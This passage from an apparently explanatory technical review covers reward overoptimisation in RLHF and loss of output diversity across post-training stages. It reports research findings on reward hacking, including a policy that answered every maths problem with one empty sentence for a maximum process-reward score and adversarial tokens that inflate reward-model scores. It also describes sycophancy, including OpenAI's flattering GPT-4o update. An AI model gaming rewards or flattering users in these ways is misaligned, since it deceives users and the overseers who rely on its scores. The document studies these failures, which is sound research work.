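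In the same experiments, a bigger judge produced a better policy even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. For a policy of 4 billion parameters, replacing a judge of the same size with one of 14 billion raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719 when the judges answered without written reasoning. However, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted the quality of the policy it trained. One judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs partway through its training and on 82.3% later, but the earlier version trained the better policy. The test pairs were stories written by people, whereas the judge compares stories written by the policy during policy training.

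### A KL penalty or an earlier stop?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, and stopping training earlier would have had the same effect.

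The penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL distance. We would expect this from the previous section's formula, because the ideal target reaches any given learned reward at the smallest possible KL distance, and a penalty pushes the policy towards that target. But in this experiment the extra learned reward did not measurably improve quality.

Lambert takes the opposite view, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be especially sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift, even with no explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to count on the penalty for better quality at the same distance, but it comes from one setup and isn't conclusive.

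β controls a policy's KL divergence from its starting point only indirectly. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies against the same reward model, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. The policies ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the start, so halving β multiplied the divergence by five. A developer who wants to stay within a KL budget has to track the divergence during training.

Too tight a limit also holds down true quality. Raychev and colleagues compared five values of β in online DPO, a method in which the judge picks the better of two fresh responses and the policy learns directly from the choice. DPO-type methods show the same rise and fall in quality. The gold rating peaked at 357 with the strongest penalty (β = 0.1) and at 1,122 with the weakest (β = 0.002). Looser limits were better across this range, and the strongest penalty prevented most of the available improvement.

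### How large a KL budget can the data support?

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues had no rule for how the amount of data affects this, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

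They derive this from a simple model. Imagine a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The comparisons cover some pairs from the stock, and the policy must then choose a suitable response for a new prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over the reference model is at most

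σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof has two halves. The first concerns the KL budget. The reference model chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its choice is just a random draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality says that if a new policy is within K nats of an old one, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Take f to be t times the reward's excess over its mean, for any positive number t. For a normal distribution, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

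gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second half concerns the data, in which M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Nothing is known about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response in the data, which contains at most 2pM suitable responses on average. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and allowing for the random number of suitable responses replaces log N with log(1 + 2pM). This limit holds for any reward model, because the argument lets the policy use the comparisons in any way.

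Take p = 0.001, so that one response in a thousand suits a given prompt:

| Comparisons (M) | Largest useful budget (nats) | Greatest possible gain | Best-of-n with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.8 | 1.3σ | n ≈ 5 |
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ | n ≈ 165 |
| 300,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ | n ≈ 1,600 |
| 3,000,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ | n ≈ 16,000 |

With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the budget beyond about 6.4 nats does not raise the maximum gain. Ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats to the useful budget but only about 0.6σ to the maximum gain.

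These are ceilings, and a real policy may stay well below them. Aouad and colleagues show that the rule is about right by constructing a case that comes close to the ceiling. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. The policy draws about e^K suitable responses at random and takes the best. The gain then grows as √min(K, log(p√(2M))), and for large M and K it is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Noisy labels don't change the rule, since with enough comparisons each response's share of wins gives nearly the right order. But this guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. With p = 0.001 that means 8 million comparisons, so the guarantee doesn't cover any row of the table.

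The model also shows what makes quality fall rather than level off. If the reward model gave each response its expected true reward given the data, the average learned reward and the average true reward would be equal however hard the policy optimised, so quality would level off and never fall. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a reward model that scores some responses higher than its data justify.

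To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of responses for each prompt, and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each amount of data, they recorded the peak gold reward that best-of-n reached across all values of n. A straight line in √log M explained 97.0 to 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, while a line in √M explained 80% and a line in M explained 57%. Replacing best-of-n with an approximation of the ideal target gave almost the same fits.

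Those percentages, which come from noiseless labels, overstate the evidence for this exact formula. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to between 95 and 96%. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fit as well as one in √log M without noise, and slightly better with it. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and many slowly growing functions look alike over such a small range. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, so the results don't show whether more comparisons per prompt would help as much. The experiments do establish that returns diminish sharply, with each tenfold increase in data producing a modest improvement.

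A developer can't calculate a budget from the formula alone either, because p is unknown. In the model, p represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, and raising it tenfold has the same effect as ten times the data. The formula is more useful for estimating how the budget changes with more data. Once pM is large, ten times the comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, whatever p is. The initial budget has to come from an experiment that finds the peak. Because reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently than best-of-n, a peak measured with best-of-n doesn't give the right budget for PPO.

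### Checking the curve with people

A gold reward model can show what happens when a proxy imperfectly copies a fixed standard, but not whether that standard matches what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since people may also choose responses that only appear to meet their wishes. On a riddle in their paper, for example, the gold model gave 0.48 to the correct answer, "A sponge", and 0.55 to a pothole, the winner out of 30,000 answers.

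Human judges find the same rise and fall. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts under penalties of different strengths, and asked paid labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers liked them less and less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of an assistant from different points in training. The assistant improved a good deal, but not in line with the reward model's predictions. Some of their earlier policies had learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, which scored well for harmlessness but made the assistant much less useful.

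*AlpacaFarm* (2023) made the most direct comparison between people and an artificial judge. In one arm, crowdworkers supplied the training comparisons and judged the finished models. As optimisation increased, the models' win rate against a fixed competitor rose, then fell. In a second arm, a single GPT-4 prompt did both jobs, and the win rate did not fall. Yet this GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 68% of the time, slightly more than another human did (66%). Its judgments were too consistent, with a held-out judgment differing from the majority only about 10% of the time, compared with about 35% for humans. When the researchers simulated 13 different annotators and added random errors, the decline returned.

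Label noise can't be the whole cause of the decline, because Gao and colleagues saw one with perfectly consistent labels. But noise degrades the reward model and can make true quality peak earlier, so experiments with a clean gold model may overestimate how long a developer can train before people judge the outputs to be getting worse. The GPT-4 judge also misranked the methods, rating best-of-1,024 far above PPO, whereas people gave PPO a win rate of 55% and best-of-1,024 about 51%.

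A gold model may also share its proxies' preferences. Raychev and colleagues built theirs from the same family of models as the proxies and trained it on Reddit votes for stories. It usually gave higher ratings to policies trained with judges that answered immediately than to those trained with judges that reasoned first. When the researchers asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the story from the higher-rated kind in only 42. The gold ratings also didn't reflect lost variety. One highly rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line.

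In *AlpacaFarm*, having people evaluate one model on 805 instructions cost $242, and tracing the curve of quality against reward takes many such evaluations. Human evaluators are also biased. The *AlpacaFarm* crowdworkers preferred longer responses, and picking the best of 16 by the learned reward raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers' preference for the finetuned summaries dropped by about 5 percentage points after correcting for length.

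## Why do learned rewards go wrong where optimisation leads?

A reward model's accuracy is an average over a test set. Optimisation favours the outputs with the highest scores, where the errors can be far larger than average. Some of these errors are random. Others arise because nobody compared outputs of that kind, because the reward model occasionally makes an enormous mistake, or because the raters tend to prefer long, flattering or familiarly worded outputs. More comparisons can reduce the random errors, but they won't remove a bias that the raters share.

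### Picking high scores picks errors too

Suppose a reward model scores ten equally good answers, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error, which averages 0.15. With 1,000 answers, that average rises to 0.32. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

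When the answers differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest, in line with earlier work by Smith and Winkler:

overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, κ is the top candidate's expected lead over the average in standard deviations, and h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, then σ is 1.41 and h² is one half. For 100 candidates κ is 2.51, so the top candidate's expected lead is 3.55, and half of that is error. A KL penalty doesn't change this split, because the ideal target raises average quality and average error by the same amount, 1/β.

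Errors of this kind make the scores too optimistic, but they can't make true quality fall, as Gao and colleagues pointed out. Quality can fall when the errors are larger for some kinds of answer than for others. Suppose 99 answers in 100 are ordinary, with a true quality of 1, and the other is strange, with a true quality of 0. The errors average zero for both kinds, but their standard deviation is 0.2 for ordinary answers and 1 for strange ones.

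| Selection | Chance that a strange answer wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.99 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.3% | 0.997 |
| Best-of-10 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 39% | 0.61 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 98% | 0.02 |

Strange answers usually score lower than ordinary ones, so light selection removes them. They return under heavy selection because, among 100 strange answers, a few have errors large enough to raise their scores above those of every ordinary answer. True quality therefore rises slightly and then collapses as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as one of four possible courses. In the other three, quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls first and rises later.

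### Outputs unlike any that people compared

Large errors are most likely where the reward model had no comparisons to learn from. Suppose raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they were more complete. A reward that adds one point per 100 words would fit those comparisons well. It would also give 30 points to a rambling answer of 3,000 words, and the data would include no comparisons that could correct this error.

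Optimisation can lead to options that a learned model overrates even when the data contain no noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the benefit of a treatment peaks at some strength t₀ between 0 and 1 and is zero at full strength. An analyst fits a model to randomised, noiseless data. The model is accurate and well calibrated on similar data, but it predicts that full strength is best, with a benefit (1 + t₀)/2 times the best achievable. If t₀ is 0.9, the analyst expects 95% of the best achievable benefit and gets none. The model's average accuracy does not reveal the error, because the optimiser picks a treatment where the model is much less accurate than usual.

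Reward finetuning creates the same problem, since the policy's outputs gradually move away from those that people compared. Wang and colleagues argue that where comparisons are sparse, superficial signs of quality dominate the score. They call these signs "survivor features" because they survive when training reduces many human concerns to one number. Their examples include long answers, deferential formatting and high-contrast image artefacts.

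Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, searched directly for inputs that a reward model scores too highly. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution instead of only the complete answer. They used the reward model's gradient to find extra tokens (words or word fragments) that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 100 tokens added to each solution, the average score from a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 0.24 to 0.95 out of 1. On eight solutions from the following year's competition, the same tokens raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92. The added tokens were typically formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which often accompany sound reasoning but don't make an argument valid.

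This weakness varies a good deal between reward models. With 100 added tokens, a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model gave the first eight solutions an average of only 0.35 and the other eight 0.38, and a Qwen model of the same size gave both sets lower averages than before. The search also had access to the reward model's gradient, which policy gradient training doesn't use. That training can find only outputs that the policy sometimes produces by itself, and a KL penalty discourages very unlikely strings.

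### Rare but enormous errors

Such strings could still be worth producing if the errors were large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse when this happens in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error and ask how quickly large values become rare.

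A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Normal distributions have light tails. Wealth is often given as an example of a heavy tail, since a few people have thousands of times the average.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, then policies can achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. They construct such a policy by raising the total probability of outputs with rewards above a threshold t to c/t, where c is any positive constant. These outputs have rewards of at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average, however large t is. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

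For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1 under the reference model. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 15 and is only 0.15 nats from the reference model. Rewards above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs under the reference model. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by about 15, but is only 0.0003 nats away. If rewards were normally distributed, a policy 0.15 nats away could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

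Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality has a light tail, its average can't rise noticeably above the reference model's when the KL divergence is close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the error, a policy can therefore have an enormous learned reward with no noticeable gain in true quality. Raising β doesn't help, because the reward can grow without limit while the penalty stays near zero. The formula for the ideal target also fails, because its normalising sum Z is infinite for every β. The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case true quality might still rise.

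The result is much better if the error has light tails and is independent of true quality. The weight exp(r/β) splits into one factor for quality and one for error, so a weaker penalty raises both. If quality has no upper limit, its average under the ideal target grows without limit as β falls.

Independence is a strong assumption, but Kwa and colleagues show that a natural weaker one, that the error averages zero at every level of quality, isn't enough even when the error has a light tail. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and all other answers have no error. A score of 6 then requires either an answer six standard deviations better than average or a mediocre answer with an error about three standard deviations above zero. The second is far more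 common, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise average quality by more than about one standard deviation.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the written texts. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail. The written texts are the better guide, because a policy starts from a model that writes sensibly.

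They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores from Starling. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary texts, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Giving that sequence a probability of 1% would move the policy 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more reward at that distance by favouring the higher-scoring texts it already writes.

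Heavy tails are a proven danger, but these measurements don't support them as the usual cause of overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, because outputs with large errors often have features that people dislike. They can't rule out that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments had heavier tails, or that a stronger search would find higher scores. They also measured the tail of the learned reward, not of its error, though a light tail in the reward makes a heavy tail in the error unlikely. Tail shape may also vary between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates it for each prompt from the highest-scoring candidates, then adjusts how much the selection relies on the top score.

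### When raters share a bias

A reward model can also go wrong by learning its raters' preferences too well. If most raters slightly favour answers that agree with them, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will favour agreement too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much optimisation amplifies such a bias. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let p be the reference model's chance of agreeing with it. Under the ideal target, that chance changes by

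p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over correcting answers.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.2 more than every correcting one. At β = 0.1, optimisation would take a reference model that agrees 30% of the time to 76%, and one that agrees 1% of the time to 7%. The same bias in the reward does much less damage when the reference model already gives correcting answers with high probability.

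Optimisation can also increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while nine agreeing answers in ten score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 0.6, for an average of 0.06. At β = 1 the chance of agreement stays at about 30%, but at β = 0.1 it rises to 87%, because the exponential gives the charming answers far more weight. A developer who checked only the average scores would conclude that the reward model favours honesty. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

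### A preference for familiar wording

A bias towards typical text directly reduces variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this is a major cause of mode collapse. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues suppose that raters therefore reward an answer partly for being typical, and they measure typicality by its log-probability under the reference model:

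r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_ref(y)

Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal target gives

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp( r_true(y)/β ) × exp( (α/β) ln p_ref(y) )

The last factor is just p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(y)/β )

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. In the earlier joke example, the reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the three jokes are equally good and α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The bias concentrates the target on the joke that was already most common, and more so as the penalty weakens. Without the bias, equally good jokes would keep their original probabilities at any β.

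To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured each answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token under two large base models, which had learned to predict text but had no preference training. The more typical answer received the higher helpfulness rating more often than chance would predict, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. In all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, the estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

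They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and compared how probable the answers were under five smaller base models. The preferred answer was more probable in about 52 to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. This is weaker evidence, because the test didn't control for correctness, and good answers may be more predictable than bad ones. One of the datasets also used labels from GPT-4 instead of people.

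The results show that raters choose typical text more often, but not that all of this preference is bias. Even in the HelpSteer pairs, the answers were matched only on correctness, so the more typical answer may also have been clearer or better organised, which a helpfulness rating should reflect.

The size of the effect on a finetuned model is also uncertain. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to only 0.0057 for the whole answer. The exponent is then 1.06 at β = 0.1, which would barely reduce variety, but it is 1.57 at β = 0.01 and 6.7 at β = 0.001. Typicality bias could therefore contribute a lot to mode collapse when the penalty is very weak, but little when it is strong. Short answers, such as one-line jokes, would lose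 more variety than essays.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a perfectly estimated reward can still contain the raters' preference for conventional answers.

### Good style and empty solutions

Tiwari and colleagues also tested what happens when a policy trains against a process reward model. They used GRPO (a policy-gradient algorithm) to finetune a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. They did one run with the smaller Skywork model as the reward model and one with the Qwen model.

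With Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers tested it on new problems and had its solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641, but rephrasing cut the trained policy's average to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy was still near zero, so it can't have reflected much progress in solving the problems.

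This result is surprising because, in an earlier test, rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the larger Skywork model's average score by only 0.02. If the smaller model behaves similarly, the policy must have found phrasings that ordinary solutions seldom contain. A reward model can therefore appear insensitive to style on a fixed test set and still reward style during training.

With the Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model identifies the first wrong step, and a solution's score is that of its worst step. A solution that makes no mathematical claim has no wrong step, so it gets the maximum score. This is both reward hacking and mode collapse, because the policy found one worthless output that got the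 maximum score on every prompt.

The Qwen model had seemed the more robust of the two. It resisted the attack with added tokens, and it was better at detecting when the numbers in a question had been changed but those in the solution had not. It lowered its score by 0.85 on average in these cases, compared with 0.45 for the larger Skywork model. Neither test included solutions without content. The policy was a small model that could solve almost none of these problems, so it could earn little reward by trying to solve them. A stronger policy might have learned some real mathematics before it found the shortcut.

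### Two cases from deployed models

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 shows how a bias can get through both training and testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

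The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor check on this reward because both relied on users' immediate reactions. If people enjoy flattery in the moment, a flattering model will do well in both. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings, so their exact contribution remains unknown.

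A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a stranger habit to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, usually in metaphors. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI audited the reward it had used to encourage this personality by comparing answers to the same problem with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

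Nobody intended to reward mentions of goblins, and OpenAI doesn't explain how the preference got into the reward. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, where OpenAI had not applied that reward. OpenAI then used some model-written answers as examples for further training, which reinforced the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

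## How much variety do language models lose, and at which training stage?

Finetuned language models usually give less varied answers than the pretrained models they started from. In the most detailed study so far, the finished models kept a little over a third of the original variety in meaning. Supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, is the main source of the loss in some models, but in others preference training also causes much of it.

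To find the stage at which variety is lost, researchers save a version of the model after each stage, give every version the same prompts and compare how varied the answers are. This works only if they know what each stage consisted of, and an early report was wrong about that.

### A model with the wrong history

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the pretrained model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving its next word a probability above 99%. If the author rewrote part of the answer and let the model continue, it often returned to the same closing sentence. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured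 97.

Raising the sampling temperature, the usual remedy for repetitive output, didn't help here. Higher temperatures even out the model's probabilities, but 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before the model had moved far from its stock reply.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. The author then learned that OpenAI hadn't trained this model with RLHF, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. According to a comment there, OpenAI had used supervised finetuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

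The correction didn't rule out RLHF as a cause either. OpenAI's Jan Leike had told another commenter that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If RLHF had narrowed the output of any of those models, text-davinci-002 could have learned the same narrowness from it. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which had higher entropy than their base models. A commenter on that post had the opposite impression from working with samples. RLHF can cause collapse, though. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes an overoptimised policy from Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments whose summaries followed one template, including the misspelling "postponees".

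### The first controlled comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their own models, so they knew how each one had been trained. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then trained it with PPO against a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons, with β set to 0.05.

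To measure variety within a prompt, they drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The PPO model scored much lower than the supervised model on the number of distinct word sequences and on embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. They also took one summary of each post and measured variety across prompts, which would fall if a model wrote in one style whatever the post was about. The PPO model was also less varied across prompts, but the gap was much smaller.

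On the first two measures, best-of-16 with the same reward model was about as varied across prompts as the supervised model, or more varied. Kirk and colleagues concluded that using a reward model can't by itself explain PPO's loss of variety. But best-of-16 can move at most 1.8 nats from the supervised model, and in Stiennon and colleagues' similar experiment, a PPO policy with the same β ended up 19 nats away. PPO may have lost more variety because it moved further. Kirk and colleagues didn't include best-of-16 in the comparison within prompts, where PPO lost the most variety.

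The lost variety came with better answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO and best-of-16 beat the supervised model on Reddit posts, and also on news articles, which the models hadn't been trained on. PPO did best on a separate instruction-following task, and its performance held up much better than the supervised model's on unfamiliar instructions with several steps.

Two results are harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, so their main finding is based on summarisation. They attribute the lack of difference to measures designed for short texts. They also found that a larger β reduced variety within prompts, although it should keep the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because a large enough β would leave the supervised model almost unchanged.

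In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, O'Mahony and colleagues tried to determine how much each training stage contributes to the loss of variety. They separated variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based finetuning affected the two differently. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that reward-based finetuning causes the loss in creative tasks.

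Both studies are early and used training recipes that developers have since changed. Kirk and colleagues' results on variety also start from the supervised model, so they can't show how much variety the model had already lost during supervised finetuning. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) nevertheless cites these results as evidence that supervised finetuning maintained diversity.

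### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include the pretrained model. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from every training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to stories and contested questions of value, and measured the embedding distance between final answers.

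Two model lines, Think and Instruct, went through supervised finetuning, then DPO (which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Think line learned to reason at length by imitating about 2.3 million solutions from two other models. The Instruct line learned to answer directly, using examples from a wider range of sources. A third line, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

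| Line | Supervised finetuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's supervised training started from the Think line's supervised version, not from the pretrained model. That version had already lost 62% of its variety, and training on the broader examples reduced that loss to 38%. Supervised finetuning can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line lost so much variety because it imitated only two models. That is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they contained reasoning.

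DPO removed 23% of the variety in one line and only 4% in the Think line. The comparisons used for DPO weren't identical, but Karouzos and colleagues think the starting point mattered more, since the Think line had little variety left to lose. If so, the loss measured at a stage depends partly on the training that came before it.

RL-Zero's 93% came with weaker performance. Its versions solved only 50 to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge model rated its stories no higher than the pretrained model's. Training that changes a model little would be expected to preserve its variety.

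These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues because the two studies measured different steps. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used checkable answers and no KL penalty, so the table has no stage like Kirk and colleagues' PPO training against a learned reward. The supervised data also differed, since the earlier study used summaries written by Reddit users.

Supervised finetuning can narrow a model further if it goes on too long. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three versions with increasing amounts of supervised training on mathematics:

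| Amount of training | Entropy of next token | Solved in one attempt | Extra solved with several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

Going from moderate to excessive training raised single-attempt accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered the share of problems solved within several attempts from 30.5% to 27.0%. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports a similar decline during supervised finetuning, which later reinforcement learning did not reverse.

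### Counting only the good answers

Some of a pretrained model's variety is mistakes. The pretrained Olmo model gets about 8.5 of 16 answers to a GSM8K problem right, and the Think model gets about 15. Wrong answers can differ in many ways, so removing them lowers most measures of variety without loss to the user.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore count variety only among outputs of adequate quality. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that described the input but let the model decide what the program should do. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as different only if they gave different outputs on at least one test input, so renaming a variable or rewriting a loop didn't count. The simplest version of their score divides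 the number of different valid programs by the number of programs generated.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Suppose a pretrained model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run, and all 8 do different things. A finetuned model also writes 32, of which 28 run, but these do only 14 different things. The pretrained model scores 8/32, or 25%, and the finetuned one 14/32, or 44%. Among working programs alone the order reverses, with 100% different for the pretrained model and 50% for the finetuned one. (This last comparison is slightly unfair, because larger samples contain more repeats, so Shypula and colleagues compare pairs of programs instead.)

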